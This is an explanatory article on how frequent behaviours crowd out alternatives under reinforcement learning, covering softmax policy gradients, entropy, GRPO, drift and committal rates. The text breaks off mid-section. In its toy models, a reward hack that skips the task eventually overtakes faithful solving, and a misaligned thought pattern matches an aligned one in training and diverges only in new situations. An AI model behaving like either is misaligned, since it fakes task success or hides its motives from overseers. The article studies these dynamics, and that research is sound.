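# How dominant behaviours crowd out alternatives in reinforcement learning, and what this implies for learned values

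## Policies, reinforcement and entropy: the background

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, receives a numerical reward for its actions. Training then adjusts the agent so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Engineers have used RL to train programs to play backgammon and video games, to control robots and, more recently, to make language models better at mathematics and programming.

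An agent collects rewards only for the actions it takes, so training has many chances to strengthen a common action and few to strengthen a rare one. The common action can grow until the agent hardly does anything else, even where a rare alternative was as good or better. This feedback loop, in which the more often an agent does something, the more training strengthens it, is called rich-get-richer dynamics. An agent that no longer tries alternatives also stops learning about them. The same loop may affect what a trained agent ends up valuing, though this is more speculative.

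### An agent with three actions

A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in a given situation. For example, a cleaning robot might sweep one room each morning, choosing between the kitchen, the hall and the workshop. A new robot might give each room a probability of one third. The probabilities can depend on the situation, so the same robot might favour the kitchen on Mondays and the workshop on Fridays. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights, and learning means changing those weights.

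The reward is the score that follows an action, here the grams of dust collected. Suppose the kitchen yields 6, the hall 2 and the workshop 1. The training procedure uses the reward to decide how to change the weights. The robot need not know about the reward or want it, so the definition leaves open what, if anything, a trained robot wants.

Whether 6 grams is a good result depends on what the robot usually gets. The advantage of an action is its reward minus the policy's current average in that situation. At even odds the robot averages 3 grams, so the kitchen has an advantage of +3, the hall −1 and the workshop −2. These advantages change when the policy changes, even if the rooms stay the same. Once the robot picks the kitchen 98 mornings in 100 and each other room once, its average is 5.91 grams, and the advantage falls to 0.09 for the kitchen and −4.91 for the workshop.

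A policy gradient method uses advantages to update the policy. After the agent acts, the method works out which change in the weights would have made that action more likely. It makes that change if the advantage was positive and the opposite change if it was negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, that subtracting a baseline such as the average leaves the expected update the same and makes it less noisy. The robot's rewards are all positive, so a rule that used the raw rewards would make sweeping the workshop more likely every time the robot happened to do it. The rule would favour the kitchen only in the long run, because the kitchen's larger rewards would produce larger updates.

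The probabilities must also add up to one. A softmax policy takes care of that by giving each action one adjustable score, called a logit, raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

probability of action i = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

Three equal logits give probabilities of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Raising the kitchen's logit by about 4.6 changes them to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). A softmax policy with finite logits never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but it can make the action so rare that in practice the agent never takes it. Because the probabilities sum to one, the hall and the workshop together lose whatever probability the kitchen gains.

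### Measuring variety

Policy entropy is a number for how spread out the policy's choices are. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as expected surprise. The surprise of an action is minus the logarithm of its probability, so a certain action carries none and a one-in-a-hundred action carries about 4.6, using natural logarithms. Entropy averages the surprise over all the actions, weighting each by how often it happens:

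H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃)

The new robot has probabilities of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so every room has a surprise of ln 3 and the entropy is 1.10, the maximum for three actions. For the settled robot, with probabilities of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the kitchen contributes 0.98 × 0.020, or about 0.020, and each of the other rooms contributes 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.046. The total is 0.112, roughly a tenth of the maximum. A robot that always does the same thing has an entropy of zero. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a figure that is easier to interpret, the number of equally likely options that would be just as varied. This is 3 for the new robot and 1.12 for the settled one.

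If the kitchen really is the dustiest room every day, the best policy is to sweep it every day, and that policy has low entropy. Petrenko and colleagues accept that the best solution to a finite decision problem is a policy with no randomness. They worry about entropy falling too early, because an agent needs to try different actions to find out what works. Entropy collapse is a large fall in policy entropy during training that leaves too little variety to learn from. Low entropy alone doesn't show whether this has happened, since a robot that spent a year comparing rooms and a robot that had one lucky week in the kitchen can both end up with an entropy of 0.112.

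### Learning from memory and learning from fresh attempts

Research on dominance draws mostly on two kinds of system. One is an agent that uses a many-layered neural network (deep RL) to learn a game or a robot-control task from stored experience. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes an influential early example. Mnih and colleagues trained the same network design on seven Atari games, with screen pixels as input and changes in the game score as reward. It beat all earlier methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three.

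Their agent chooses actions using a network's estimates of how much future reward each will bring, not a softmax policy. It takes the action with the highest estimate, except for some fraction of the time when it picks at random. That fraction fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames and then stayed there. With three actions, a 10% random share would give the highest-rated action a probability of 93.3% and each of the others 3.3%. The agent also uses experience replay, which means it keeps a memory of the most recent million frames and updates the network on 32 steps drawn at random from that memory.

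The other kind of system is the language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2025) describes this in RL terms, with the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and a softmax over every token in the model's vocabulary as the policy. One answer may be a sequence of thousands of these choices.

The reward for an answer can come from a learned judge, another model trained to predict what people prefer, or from a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calls the second case RLVR, for RL with verifiable rewards. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the simplest such reward, which is 1 if the program accepts the answer and 0 otherwise.

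Many of these studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a group-based RL method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several answers to the same prompt. The advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a group of eight with two right answers has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one of the eight is right, it gets +2.65. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, the rewards are equal and the group does not push the model in any direction. Lambert explains that this method pulls the model towards its own successful answers and away from the rest of the group.

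This scoring affects which behaviours can come to dominate. The program checks only the final result, so two right answers reached by different methods earn the same reward, and the method the model already uses more often appears in more of the right answers. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so in a right answer the step that solved the problem gets the same credit as a stock opening phrase or a detour that led nowhere.

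Petrenko and colleagues call policy gradient methods "on-policy by nature", because after each update they need a new set of samples from the updated policy. An on-policy agent learns only from its own current behaviour, so its present habits determine what data it learns from next. Training is a little looser in practice, and Lambert notes that one to four update steps per batch of samples is common. Because the model changes between these steps, the method weights each sample by how much more or less likely it has become since the model wrote it, and limits how far that weight can drive the update. But the samples still come from a very recent version of the same model.

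Suppose the cleaning robot has settled at (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) when building work starts in the workshop, which now yields 10 grams a day. The robot's average is 6.00, so the workshop has an advantage of +4, by far the largest of any option. But the robot sweeps the workshop only about one morning in a hundred, and until it does, its data won't reflect the change.

Suppose instead that the workshop had always yielded 6 grams, the same as the kitchen, and that the robot happened to visit the kitchen more often in its first week. The kitchen habit may well persist and grow, because under the softmax update a frequent action gains faster than a rare one with the same advantage. A behaviour can therefore become dominant because it earns more reward or only because it was more frequent early on, and the final policy looks much the same in both cases.

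Mnih and colleagues wrote that if the action with the highest estimate is to move left, samples from the left-hand side will dominate the training data. The resulting feedback loop could leave the network stuck in a poor solution or make its estimates diverge. They used experience replay partly to address this, since it averages the data over many earlier versions of the agent. An agent that learns from such data is off-policy. Replay reduces the influence of the agent's current behaviour on its training data but doesn't remove it. The memory holds only what the agent itself has done, so it contains no data about a room that no earlier version of the robot swept.

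### From behaviours to values

Shard theory is an attempt to explain how reinforcement shapes what agents value, as well as what they do. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, which form through reinforcement events. In its example, a friend's smile triggers the brain's reward centre, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Udell and Noosphere89, writing on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, apply the same idea to artificial neural networks. They define a shard as a computation that steers behaviour in certain contexts, and argue that reinforcement makes it more likely to trigger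 again on similar inputs. A value in this sense can be quite small and local, and one agent can have many.

Dominant values might crowd out others, as dominant behaviours can. An agent might start with several shards, which are values triggered by particular situations. If reinforcement strengthens whichever shard was active when the reward came, the shard active most often would gain most and might end up steering everything the agent does. But shards that trigger in different situations may not compete at all, just as a taste for jokes does not have to displace a fear of heights.

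It also matters whether dominance occurs at the level of the token, the strategy, the trait or the value. When a language model adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 100, for example, the competition at the token level is over the next word at one point in the answer. Researchers measure this competition when they average policy entropy over tokens.

A strategy is a set of outputs that solve the problem in the same way and tend to gain reinforcement together. To add the numbers from 1 to 100, the model could pair them off (1 with 100, 2 with 99), apply the formula n(n+1)/2 or write a short program. Variety in tokens is a poor guide to variety in strategies. A model that only ever pairs the numbers off can still word that method in many ways, which keeps its entropy high. Entropy can also be very low when strategies are varied. Suppose the first token of a 200-token answer is an even three-way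 choice between the methods and every later token is nearly certain. The first token has an entropy of 1.10 nats, so the average per token is about 1.10/200, or 0.0055. That looks like total collapse, even though all three strategies are equally likely. Verma treats strategy collapse separately from entropy collapse, in a chapter titled "Strategy Collapse Comes First".

A trait is any property that an output, or the reasoning behind it, has or lacks, and whose frequency researchers can track through training. Examples include double-checking the sum, opening with an apology, and mentioning in the reasoning how someone will grade the answer. The same trait can appear with different strategies, so a model could keep all three methods of adding the numbers while one trait, such as the apology, spreads to every answer.

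A value, finally, is a learned influence on decisions that is active in some situations and that past reinforcement has strengthened. Values are the least closely linked to visible behaviour. Suppose the cleaning robot has one shard that pulls it towards dust and another that pulls it towards its charger, and both the dust and the charger are in the kitchen. The robot goes there every day, so its entropy is close to zero even though it has two values. Moving the charger to the hall would reveal the second value. A robot with only the dust shard would sweep different rooms as the dust moved around, so its behaviour would look quite varied despite serving a single value. Researchers can count tokens, strategies and traits in what an agent produces, but they have to infer its values from how its choices change when the situation does.

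## Why frequent actions gain faster under the softmax update

How fast a policy gradient method strengthens an action depends on the action's advantage and on how often the policy already takes it. The dependence on frequency comes from the softmax, and it is easiest to see with exact gradients, which are computed from the true probability and reward of every action. Real training estimates gradients from small samples, so chance also affects the updates.

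### Probability times advantage

If the training procedure raises the logit of a room with probability p by a tiny amount d, the softmax raises that probability by d × p × (1 − p) and lowers each other room's probability q by d × p × q. The same increase in logit therefore raises the probability of a room at 50% about 25 times as much as that of a room at 1%. Multiplying each room's change in probability by its reward and adding the results gives the change in the robot's average reward, which is d × p × (the raised room's reward − the current average), where the difference in brackets is the raised room's advantage.

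Gradient ascent moves every logit in proportion to what a nudge to it would add to the average reward. For an action a with probability pₐ and advantage Aₐ, this means

rate of change of zₐ = pₐ × Aₐ

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) bases its analysis on this formula. The factor pₐ is also the share of samples in which the action appears. The side effects of crediting the other actions cancel on average because the probability-weighted advantages sum to zero.

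When the workshop began to yield 10 grams, it had an advantage of +4 for the settled robot, but its logit would have risen at a rate of only 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. For a new robot that chose evenly among the rooms, the workshop would have the same advantage, but its logit would rise at a rate of 1/3 × 4 = 1.33, 33 times as fast.

### Two actions with the same reward

The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, since ln(pₐ/p_b) = zₐ − z_b. Two actions with the same reward also have the same advantage, A, so

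rate of change of ln(pₐ/p_b) = A × (pₐ − p_b)

If two equally rewarded actions have a positive advantage A, the more frequent one pulls further ahead. A can only be positive if the policy still spends some of its time on something worse. If a robot had only two rooms to choose from, each yielding 6 grams, both advantages would be zero and its policy would not change. If both actions are worse than average, the more frequent one's logit falls faster.

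Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved that when several actions tie for the best reward and at least one other action is worse, the ratio between a more frequent and a less frequent tied action never stops growing. Their proof tracks v = e^(−z), where z is the action's logit. This quantity changes at a rate of −A/Z, where Z is the sum of e^z over all the actions. The action's own probability does not appear in this rate, so the v's of two equally rewarded actions fall at the same speed and stay a fixed distance apart.

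Suppose the kitchen and the workshop both yield 6 grams and the hall yields 2. The robot starts with probabilities of 50% for the kitchen, 30% for the workshop and 20% for the hall. If each logit starts as the logarithm of its probability, v is 2 for the kitchen and 3.33 for the workshop. By the time the kitchen's v has fallen to 1, the workshop's has fallen to 2.33, and the kitchen has gone from 1.67 to 2.33 times as frequent as the workshop.

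Barzdukas and colleagues left open whether the less frequent winner keeps some share in the long run. An identity used in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) answers the question. The logits always add up to the same total under this update, because the pₐ × Aₐ terms sum to zero. The hall's logit falls without limit, so some other logit has to rise without limit. It can't be the workshop's, since the workshop's v can never fall below 1.33, its fixed distance from the kitchen's v. So the kitchen's logit must rise without limit, and the workshop's share goes to zero.

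When the hall is down to 1%, the kitchen has 78% and the workshop 21%. The robot then needs about ten times as much further training before the kitchen reaches 91% and the workshop falls to 9%. The kitchen's share grows more slowly because the advantage of both good rooms comes entirely from the hall, which the robot has almost stopped visiting.

Ties like this may be common, because a reward usually depends on only a few properties of what an agent does. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before RL affects the result, published several toy models of this in 2026. One has two equally good actions and a worse one, and whichever good action starts out more likely comes to dominate. They give the example of an AI that can complete a coding task while feeling happy or distressed. If the reward is the same either way, RL can amplify whichever state was more common at the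 start. They also give a shorter proof that the ratio grows, and credit the original proof to Barzdukas and colleagues.

### A better action that starts out rare

A frequent action can also gain faster than one with a higher reward, at least for a while. In another of Geodesic's models, an AI can solve a task faithfully, which works on 80% of tasks, use a hack that always earns the reward without doing the task, or fail. The average rewards are 0.8 for the faithful solution, 1 for the hack and 0 for failure. Suppose the hack starts at 5%, the faithful solution at 45% and failure at 50%. The average reward is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.41.

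| | Hack | Faithful solution | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Starting probability | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Advantage | +0.59 | +0.39 | −0.41 |
| Rate of change of logit | +0.0295 | +0.1755 | −0.205 |

The hack has the larger advantage, but the faithful solution's logit grows about six times as fast. If we run the equations forward, the hack's probability falls from 5% to about 2.4% while the faithful solution's climbs to 96%. The hack then recovers, slowly at first, and the two are equally likely after about 250 units of time, where one unit is a single step at a learning rate of 1. Someone who stopped training after 100 units would have a model that almost always solved the task faithfully, and might wrongly conclude that more training wouldn't change this.

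Geodesic's simulations showed the same pattern. The policy learned the hack when the hack and the faithful solution started with equal probabilities. When the hack started out rare enough, the policy learned the faithful solution first, then moved to the hack with enough further training. Rich-get-richer dynamics can therefore protect the behaviour developers would want, but only for a limited time.

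Failure causes much of the delay. At the start, it lowers the average reward to 0.41, which gives the faithful solution an advantage it would not have against the hack alone. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) calls this self-trapping. When a policy concentrates on a second-best action, worse actions keep the average reward below that action's reward, so the action keeps gaining. The best action's logit also rises, but slowly, because its update is scaled by its tiny probability.

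Mei and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients, a softmax policy converges to the best action from any starting point with finite logits. In problems with many situations, their proof also requires training to start in each one with positive probability. They give an example in which the policy never improves in a situation that training leaves out.

The guarantee allows learning to be very slow. After t steps, the shortfall between the best possible reward and the policy's average reward is at most proportional to 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action has at any point in training. The factor 1/c² is 100 if c is 10%, and a million if c is 0.1%. When all actions start out equally likely, the best action never falls below its starting probability, so c is at least one divided by the number of actions.

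An upper bound could be far too pessimistic, so Mei and colleagues also tested an example with three actions, whose rewards were 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the actions started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When the first two probabilities were swapped, so that the best action started at 1% and the second-best at 5%, the policy came to favour the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

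Wang and colleagues showed that long delays are unavoidable when the best action starts with a small probability x and there is a single second-best action and at least one worse one. If x shrinks while the proportions among the other actions stay fixed, the number of steps needed to get close to the best reward grows at least as fast as 1/x^(K−1), where K is the number of actions. With three actions that is 1/x², so making the best action ten times rarer makes the wait roughly a hundred times longer. The delay again arises because the logits have a constant total. As the worse actions' logits fall, the second-best action's logit rises to compensate, and the best action's probability falls far below x before it recovers. Their theorem covers a table of separate logits with exact gradients, and they say it remains open which of their results hold in realistic training.

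### Whole policies in place of single actions

The same mathematics applies if the options are entire ways of behaving. Barzdukas and colleagues treat a language model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies whose weights are set by a softmax. Each policy's reward is its average reward over the training tasks, and its weight changes just as an action's probability does above.

An experiment on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, tested this idea. The model was first fine-tuned on example answers from two invented characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled "Distribution: A" correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. The model then spoke as each character about half the time. Next, it was trained with GRPO on only the questions labelled A, with a reward for correct answers. It came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A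 rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions under the two labels were identical. When the GRPO training used questions labelled B instead, the model came to answer as Bob.

Reward determined which character was selected here, since Bob earned nothing on A and neither character started out more likely. A larger version had twenty characters, each answering a different three of six labels. RL on three of the labels raised the one character that answered all three to a probability of about 1. Every character had started at roughly one in twenty, and none was common enough to trap the policy.

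A third experiment comes closer to testing frequency. Barzdukas and colleagues labelled questions with years and built characters that answer questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones. The initial examples were 80% from the 2024 character, 15% from the 2025 one and 5% from the 2026 one. They then trained the model with RL on questions from 2025, which the 2025 and 2026 characters answer equally well. Afterwards the model spoke as the 2025 character 81% of the time, so that character was at least four times as common as the 2026 one, up from three times in the initial examples.

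The softmax result predicts a widening gap like this one, but the gap is only weak evidence for it. The evaluation always took the model's most likely next token, which exaggerates any lead, and GRPO on small groups adds randomness. Further RL on 2026 questions, which only the 2026 character answers, raised that character to 96%. So a large lead did not stop a clearly better-rewarded policy from taking over within 500 steps.

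Geodesic model motives in a similar way. In their third model, an AI has three patterns of thought, one ineffective, one aligned and one misaligned. The aligned and misaligned patterns succeed equally often in training, so whichever starts out more common comes to dominate. The training curves look the same in every run. The runs differ only in new situations, where the misaligned pattern behaves differently. How motives actually spread when large models are trained is a separate empirical question.

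### When the update ignores frequency

To find out how much of this comes from the rewards and how much from the softmax, one can change the update and keep the rewards. Ordinary gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how far the logits move. The natural policy gradient measures it by how far the policy's probabilities move. Shifting a rare action's logit hardly changes the policy, so the natural gradient can afford a larger shift, and the factor pₐ cancels out. Each logit then changes at a rate equal to its advantage, and

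rate of change of pₐ = pₐ × Aₐ

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how strategies spread through a population. Each strategy grows in proportion to how its payoff compares with the population average (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026, *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*). A common strategy adds more members than a rare one with the same payoff, but both grow by the same percentage.

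In the example with the hack, the replicator equation gives the same two numbers, 0.0295 for the hack and 0.1755 for the faithful solution, but here they are rates of change of the probabilities. Relative to its probability, the hack initially grows faster than the faithful solution, at 0.59 against 0.39. The faithful solution starts out nine times as likely, and the log of that ratio shrinks by 0.2 per unit of time, so the hack catches up after ln 9/0.2, or about 11 units. The ordinary update took about 250. Some of that difference arises because the natural gradient takes bigger steps, so it is better to compare how the delay grows as the higher-reward action gets rarer.

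With only two actions, both delays have exact formulas. The table gives how long the better action takes to go from its starting probability to 50%, in units of 1/gap, where the gap is the difference between the two rewards.

| Starting probability of the better action | Natural policy gradient | Ordinary softmax update |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 5,009 |

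Under the natural gradient, the delay grows with the logarithm of the action's rarity, so reducing its probability from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the delay. Under the ordinary update, the delay is roughly proportional to the rarity, so the same reduction multiplies it by more than ninety. These figures assume there are no worse actions, which can lengthen the delay further.

When one action is best, both the ordinary and the natural gradient updates eventually reach it. Under the ordinary update, though, training can easily end before a rare best action overtakes a frequent, second-best one. This long delay comes from combining the softmax parametrisation with ordinary gradient steps, as does the growing lead of the more frequent action when two are equally good. The natural gradient keeps the ratio between equally good actions fixed, so the robot that started at 50% kitchen and 30% workshop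 would end at 62.5% and 37.5%.

Slow recovery also matters when rewards change, as they did for the robot's workshop. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compared the softmax policy gradient with Hedge, an algorithm that amounts to the replicator equation in discrete steps. Each algorithm played matching pennies, in which one player wins by showing the same side of a coin as the opponent. The opponent showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The paper measured how far each algorithm fell short of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

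Hedge's shortfall stayed constant regardless of the game's length, while the policy gradient's shortfall grew with it. With a useless third action that forfeits the round, the policy gradient's shortfall grew in direct proportion to the game's length. By the time the opponent switched, the policy chose tails so rarely that the logit for tails could hardly rise. Even Hedge adapts slowly. In a game of 100 rounds, it needs the 40 rounds after the switch to undo the preference it built up in the first 40.

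Hennes and colleagues weaken the effect of frequency by changing one line of the policy gradient so that the update skips the softmax and the logits follow the advantages directly. This method beat the ordinary policy gradient on small poker games and the card game Goofspiel. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) describes another approach, the escort transform, which replaces the softmax with a different parametrisation.

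Wang and colleagues found that sampling from an older version of the policy can help. If the samples come from a fixed policy for long enough, training pulls the current policy towards the old probabilities multiplied by the rewards, which is again the replicator equation in discrete steps. With a suitable interval between refreshes, the wait for a rare best action grows only slightly faster than 1/x, compared with at least 1/x² for the standard on-policy method with three actions. This favours somewhat stale data, which people who train language models usually try to avoid.

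Mei and Osband keep the softmax but remove most of the influence of actions with negative advantages, so worse actions no longer trap the policy. Their method escaped far faster from the starting point where the ordinary update had needed 7,000 steps. But the factor pₐ remains, and their bound on the escape time still grows as the policy puts more probability on its most likely action.

All of this theory treats each logit as a separate number. In a neural network, the same weights produce the logits for every situation, so strengthening an action in one situation can strengthen or weaken it in others. Mei and Osband constructed a case with shared weights in which their method gets stuck at a policy that is not the best. But in a test on images of handwritten digits, a small network recovered faster with their method than with the ordinary update. Geodesic say their own models, which have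 one task, a handful of options and a softmax, "definitely aren't proof" that language models behave the same way. They suggest testing this by giving a model a harmless habit before RL and tracking how its frequency changes.

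## How limited sampling fixes early luck and hides rare behaviours

An exact gradient step changes each action's logit in proportion to that action's probability times its advantage, but a real agent learns only from the actions it samples. When it samples action a, which has advantage Aₐ, a policy gradient step with learning rate η raises that action's logit by η × (1 − pₐ) × Aₐ and lowers the logit of each other action b by η × p_b × Aₐ. Over many samples from the same policy, the average change to action a's logit approaches the exact update, η × pₐ × Aₐ. But the policy changes after every step, so chance results early in training affect which actions the agent samples later.

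Suppose the new robot chooses evenly among its three rooms, and the kitchen and the workshop both yield 6 grams while the hall yields 2. The average is 4.67 grams, so each good room has an advantage of +1.33. With exact gradients, the logits of the two good rooms would rise together and the rooms would stay equally likely. But a robot that learns from samples visits only one room each morning. If it goes to the kitchen first and the learning rate is 0.1, the kitchen's logit rises by 0.089 and the other two fall by 0.044. On the second morning, the kitchen has a probability of 36.4%, and the workshop and the hall have 31.8% each. The workshop has lost as much probability as the hall, even though it yields as much as the kitchen.

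### Drift between equal actions

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) tested this effect with GRPO in a small problem where three tokens were all correct answers. Even when the three started out equally likely, random sampling led one token to take over within 300 training steps. The total probability of a correct answer stayed high, so the decline of the other two was not visible in the accuracy. Tokens that became rare enough did not come back. A token with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight samples.

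Researchers disagree about whether GRPO also widens such gaps on average. According to *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, it does, because a token that appears twice as often gets twice the total push. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) uses a model in which GRPO keeps the odds between two correct solutions constant on average, as the replicator equation does. But nothing restores the odds if random sampling shifts them, so variety can still disappear.

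*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this second process to genetic drift, the chance changes in how common a gene variant is in a finite population. The fluctuations are proportional to the learning rate and shrink with the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the group size halves them. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives an exact result for a simpler case, a body of text in which newly generated text keeps replacing some of the old. A variant's expected share in the next generation equals its present share, but the fluctuations add up until only one variant is left. A variant that fills 30 of 100 positions has a 30% chance of taking over. This is only a rough guide to RL, because a softmax policy never loses an action completely.

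Drift and the feedback loop can also work together. In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) analysed a problem with a best action, a second action that is worse by a tiny gap, and many actions that are much worse. As the bad actions lose probability, the two good ones gain. Noise creates a small difference between their probabilities, which grows exponentially because the more frequent action gains faster. By the time the bad actions have negligible probability, one good action has almost all of it.

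Which of the two best actions wins is close to random unless the learning rate is roughly as small as the square of the gap between them. For a gap of 0.002, that means a few millionths. If the slightly worse action wins, the policy has to shift to the better one from a very unfavourable starting point, and it may not recover within the planned training time. The proof covers a continuous-time version of the algorithm, but simulations of the ordinary step-by-step version showed the same behaviour. The effect did not appear in simulations with only one bad action, which suggests that it needs several.

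### Settling for good on a worse action

Lattimore notes that the sampled softmax update eventually finds the best action. Some other algorithms can get stuck permanently, and *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the committal rate to explain why. This rate measures how quickly the total probability of all other actions shrinks if the agent happens to sample the same action at every step. If that probability shrinks like 1/t^α after t steps, the committal rate is α. A rate of zero means the policy never commits, and an infinite rate means the probability shrinks faster than any power of 1/t, for example exponentially.

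The threshold is a committal rate of 1. The probability that an agent samples one action forever is the product of that action's probabilities at every step. If the probability left for other actions is 1/t from the second step on, the product after T steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ..., which equals 1/T and goes to zero, so the agent is certain to try something else at some point. If the probability left is 1/t², the product never falls below one half, so the agent has at least an even chance of never trying anything else. Mei and colleagues proved that an algorithm can be certain of reaching the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. This condition is not sufficient, because a policy that never changes has a rate of zero and never learns.

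The natural policy gradient fails this test, although its updates don't depend on an action's frequency when the gradients are exact. With sampling, the agent sees only the reward of the action it took, so the update raises that action's logit in proportion to the reward divided by the action's probability and leaves the other logits alone. Dividing by the probability makes up for how seldom the agent takes the action, so the update is correct on average. But if all rewards are positive, any action the agent takes becomes more likely, even the worst one. If the agent keeps taking the same action, its logit rises by at least a fixed amount each time, so the probability left for the other actions shrinks exponentially and the committal rate is infinite.

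For example, suppose a robot chooses each morning between two rooms with rewards of 1 and 0.8. It is equally likely to pick either at first, and its learning rate is 1. If it picks the worse room on the first morning, the probability of picking that room again rises to 83%, then to 93% after a second visit and 97% after a third. Multiplying the probabilities for every morning, including the initial 50%, gives about a 36% chance that the robot chooses the worse room forever. With exact gradients, the same method would converge to the better room exponentially fast.

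The ordinary softmax update has a committal rate of 1. Its step contains the factor 1 − pₐ, so each repetition of a common action adds less than the one before. Because the update depends on how often an action is sampled, it is slow to promote a rare best action, but it also stops a run of luck from becoming permanent. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the sampled softmax update reaches the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. The proof in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) assumes that no two actions have the same reward.

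Mei and colleagues proved that this trade-off is general. Without outside information that separates the best action from the others, an algorithm that is certain to reach the best action has a shortfall that shrinks no faster than 1/t, and any algorithm that sometimes learns faster will also sometimes fail for good. They suggest this is why popular RL methods based on the natural gradient give such different results with different random seeds. Their remedy is to run the fast algorithm several times and keep the best run. If each run had a 40% chance of failing, five independent runs would all fail about 1% of the time.

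These results depend on noiseless rewards, and the permanent failure also depends on the baseline, which is the amount the method subtracts from the reward. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) showed that a low baseline makes an agent repeat its early choices, while a high one makes it move away from them. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that subtracting the policy's average reward is enough for the sampled natural gradient to reach the best action. Methods for language models usually subtract such an average, so very slow recovery is a bigger worry for them than permanent lock-in of this kind.

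### The key and the hammer

GRPO has a different problem with rare actions, because a group whose answers all earn the same reward teaches the model nothing.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how much this matters. They trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles in which one to three obstacles block the exit from a room, with two tools beside each obstacle. For example, a locked chest might come with a key and a hammer. Normally the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a few games the lock has changed, and only the hammer works. Every failed attempt produces the same message, "nothing", so a player whose key has failed can't tell whether it was bad luck or the lock has changed.

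The best decision can still be calculated. If a fraction v of chests have changed, the probability that this one has changed after k failures of the key is

v / [v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ]

When v is 5%, this probability is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. On the last attempt the game allows, the hammer is the better choice once the probability passes 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then switches.

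The models learned from 9 million games played by a scripted player, which switched tools with these probabilities. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues therefore knew what habits the base models should have, and the models copied them closely. The researchers then trained the models with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room within the step limit.

RL made the models more decisive rather than more stubborn, even though most winning games use the key. The table shows how much probability the models gave to the hammer compared with the key.

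| Chests that change | Failures so far | Ideal belief | Base model | After RL | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

In all six combinations of reward and group size tested, the models switched less often where switching lowered the expected reward and more often where it raised it. On new problems, RL closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible player. So an action that is common overall does not take over in every situation. After two failures, the hammer works more often than the key, and the models tried it often enough at that point for the difference to appear in their rewards.

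Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then made the switch rare. They mixed in games by a second scripted player who kept trying the key until it had failed four times, when it was too late for a switch to matter. Depending on the mixture, between 1 in 23 and 1 in 23,000 decisions in the training games were switches after two failures. They tested seven such levels, with ten base models and three group sizes at each, for a total of 210 RL runs.

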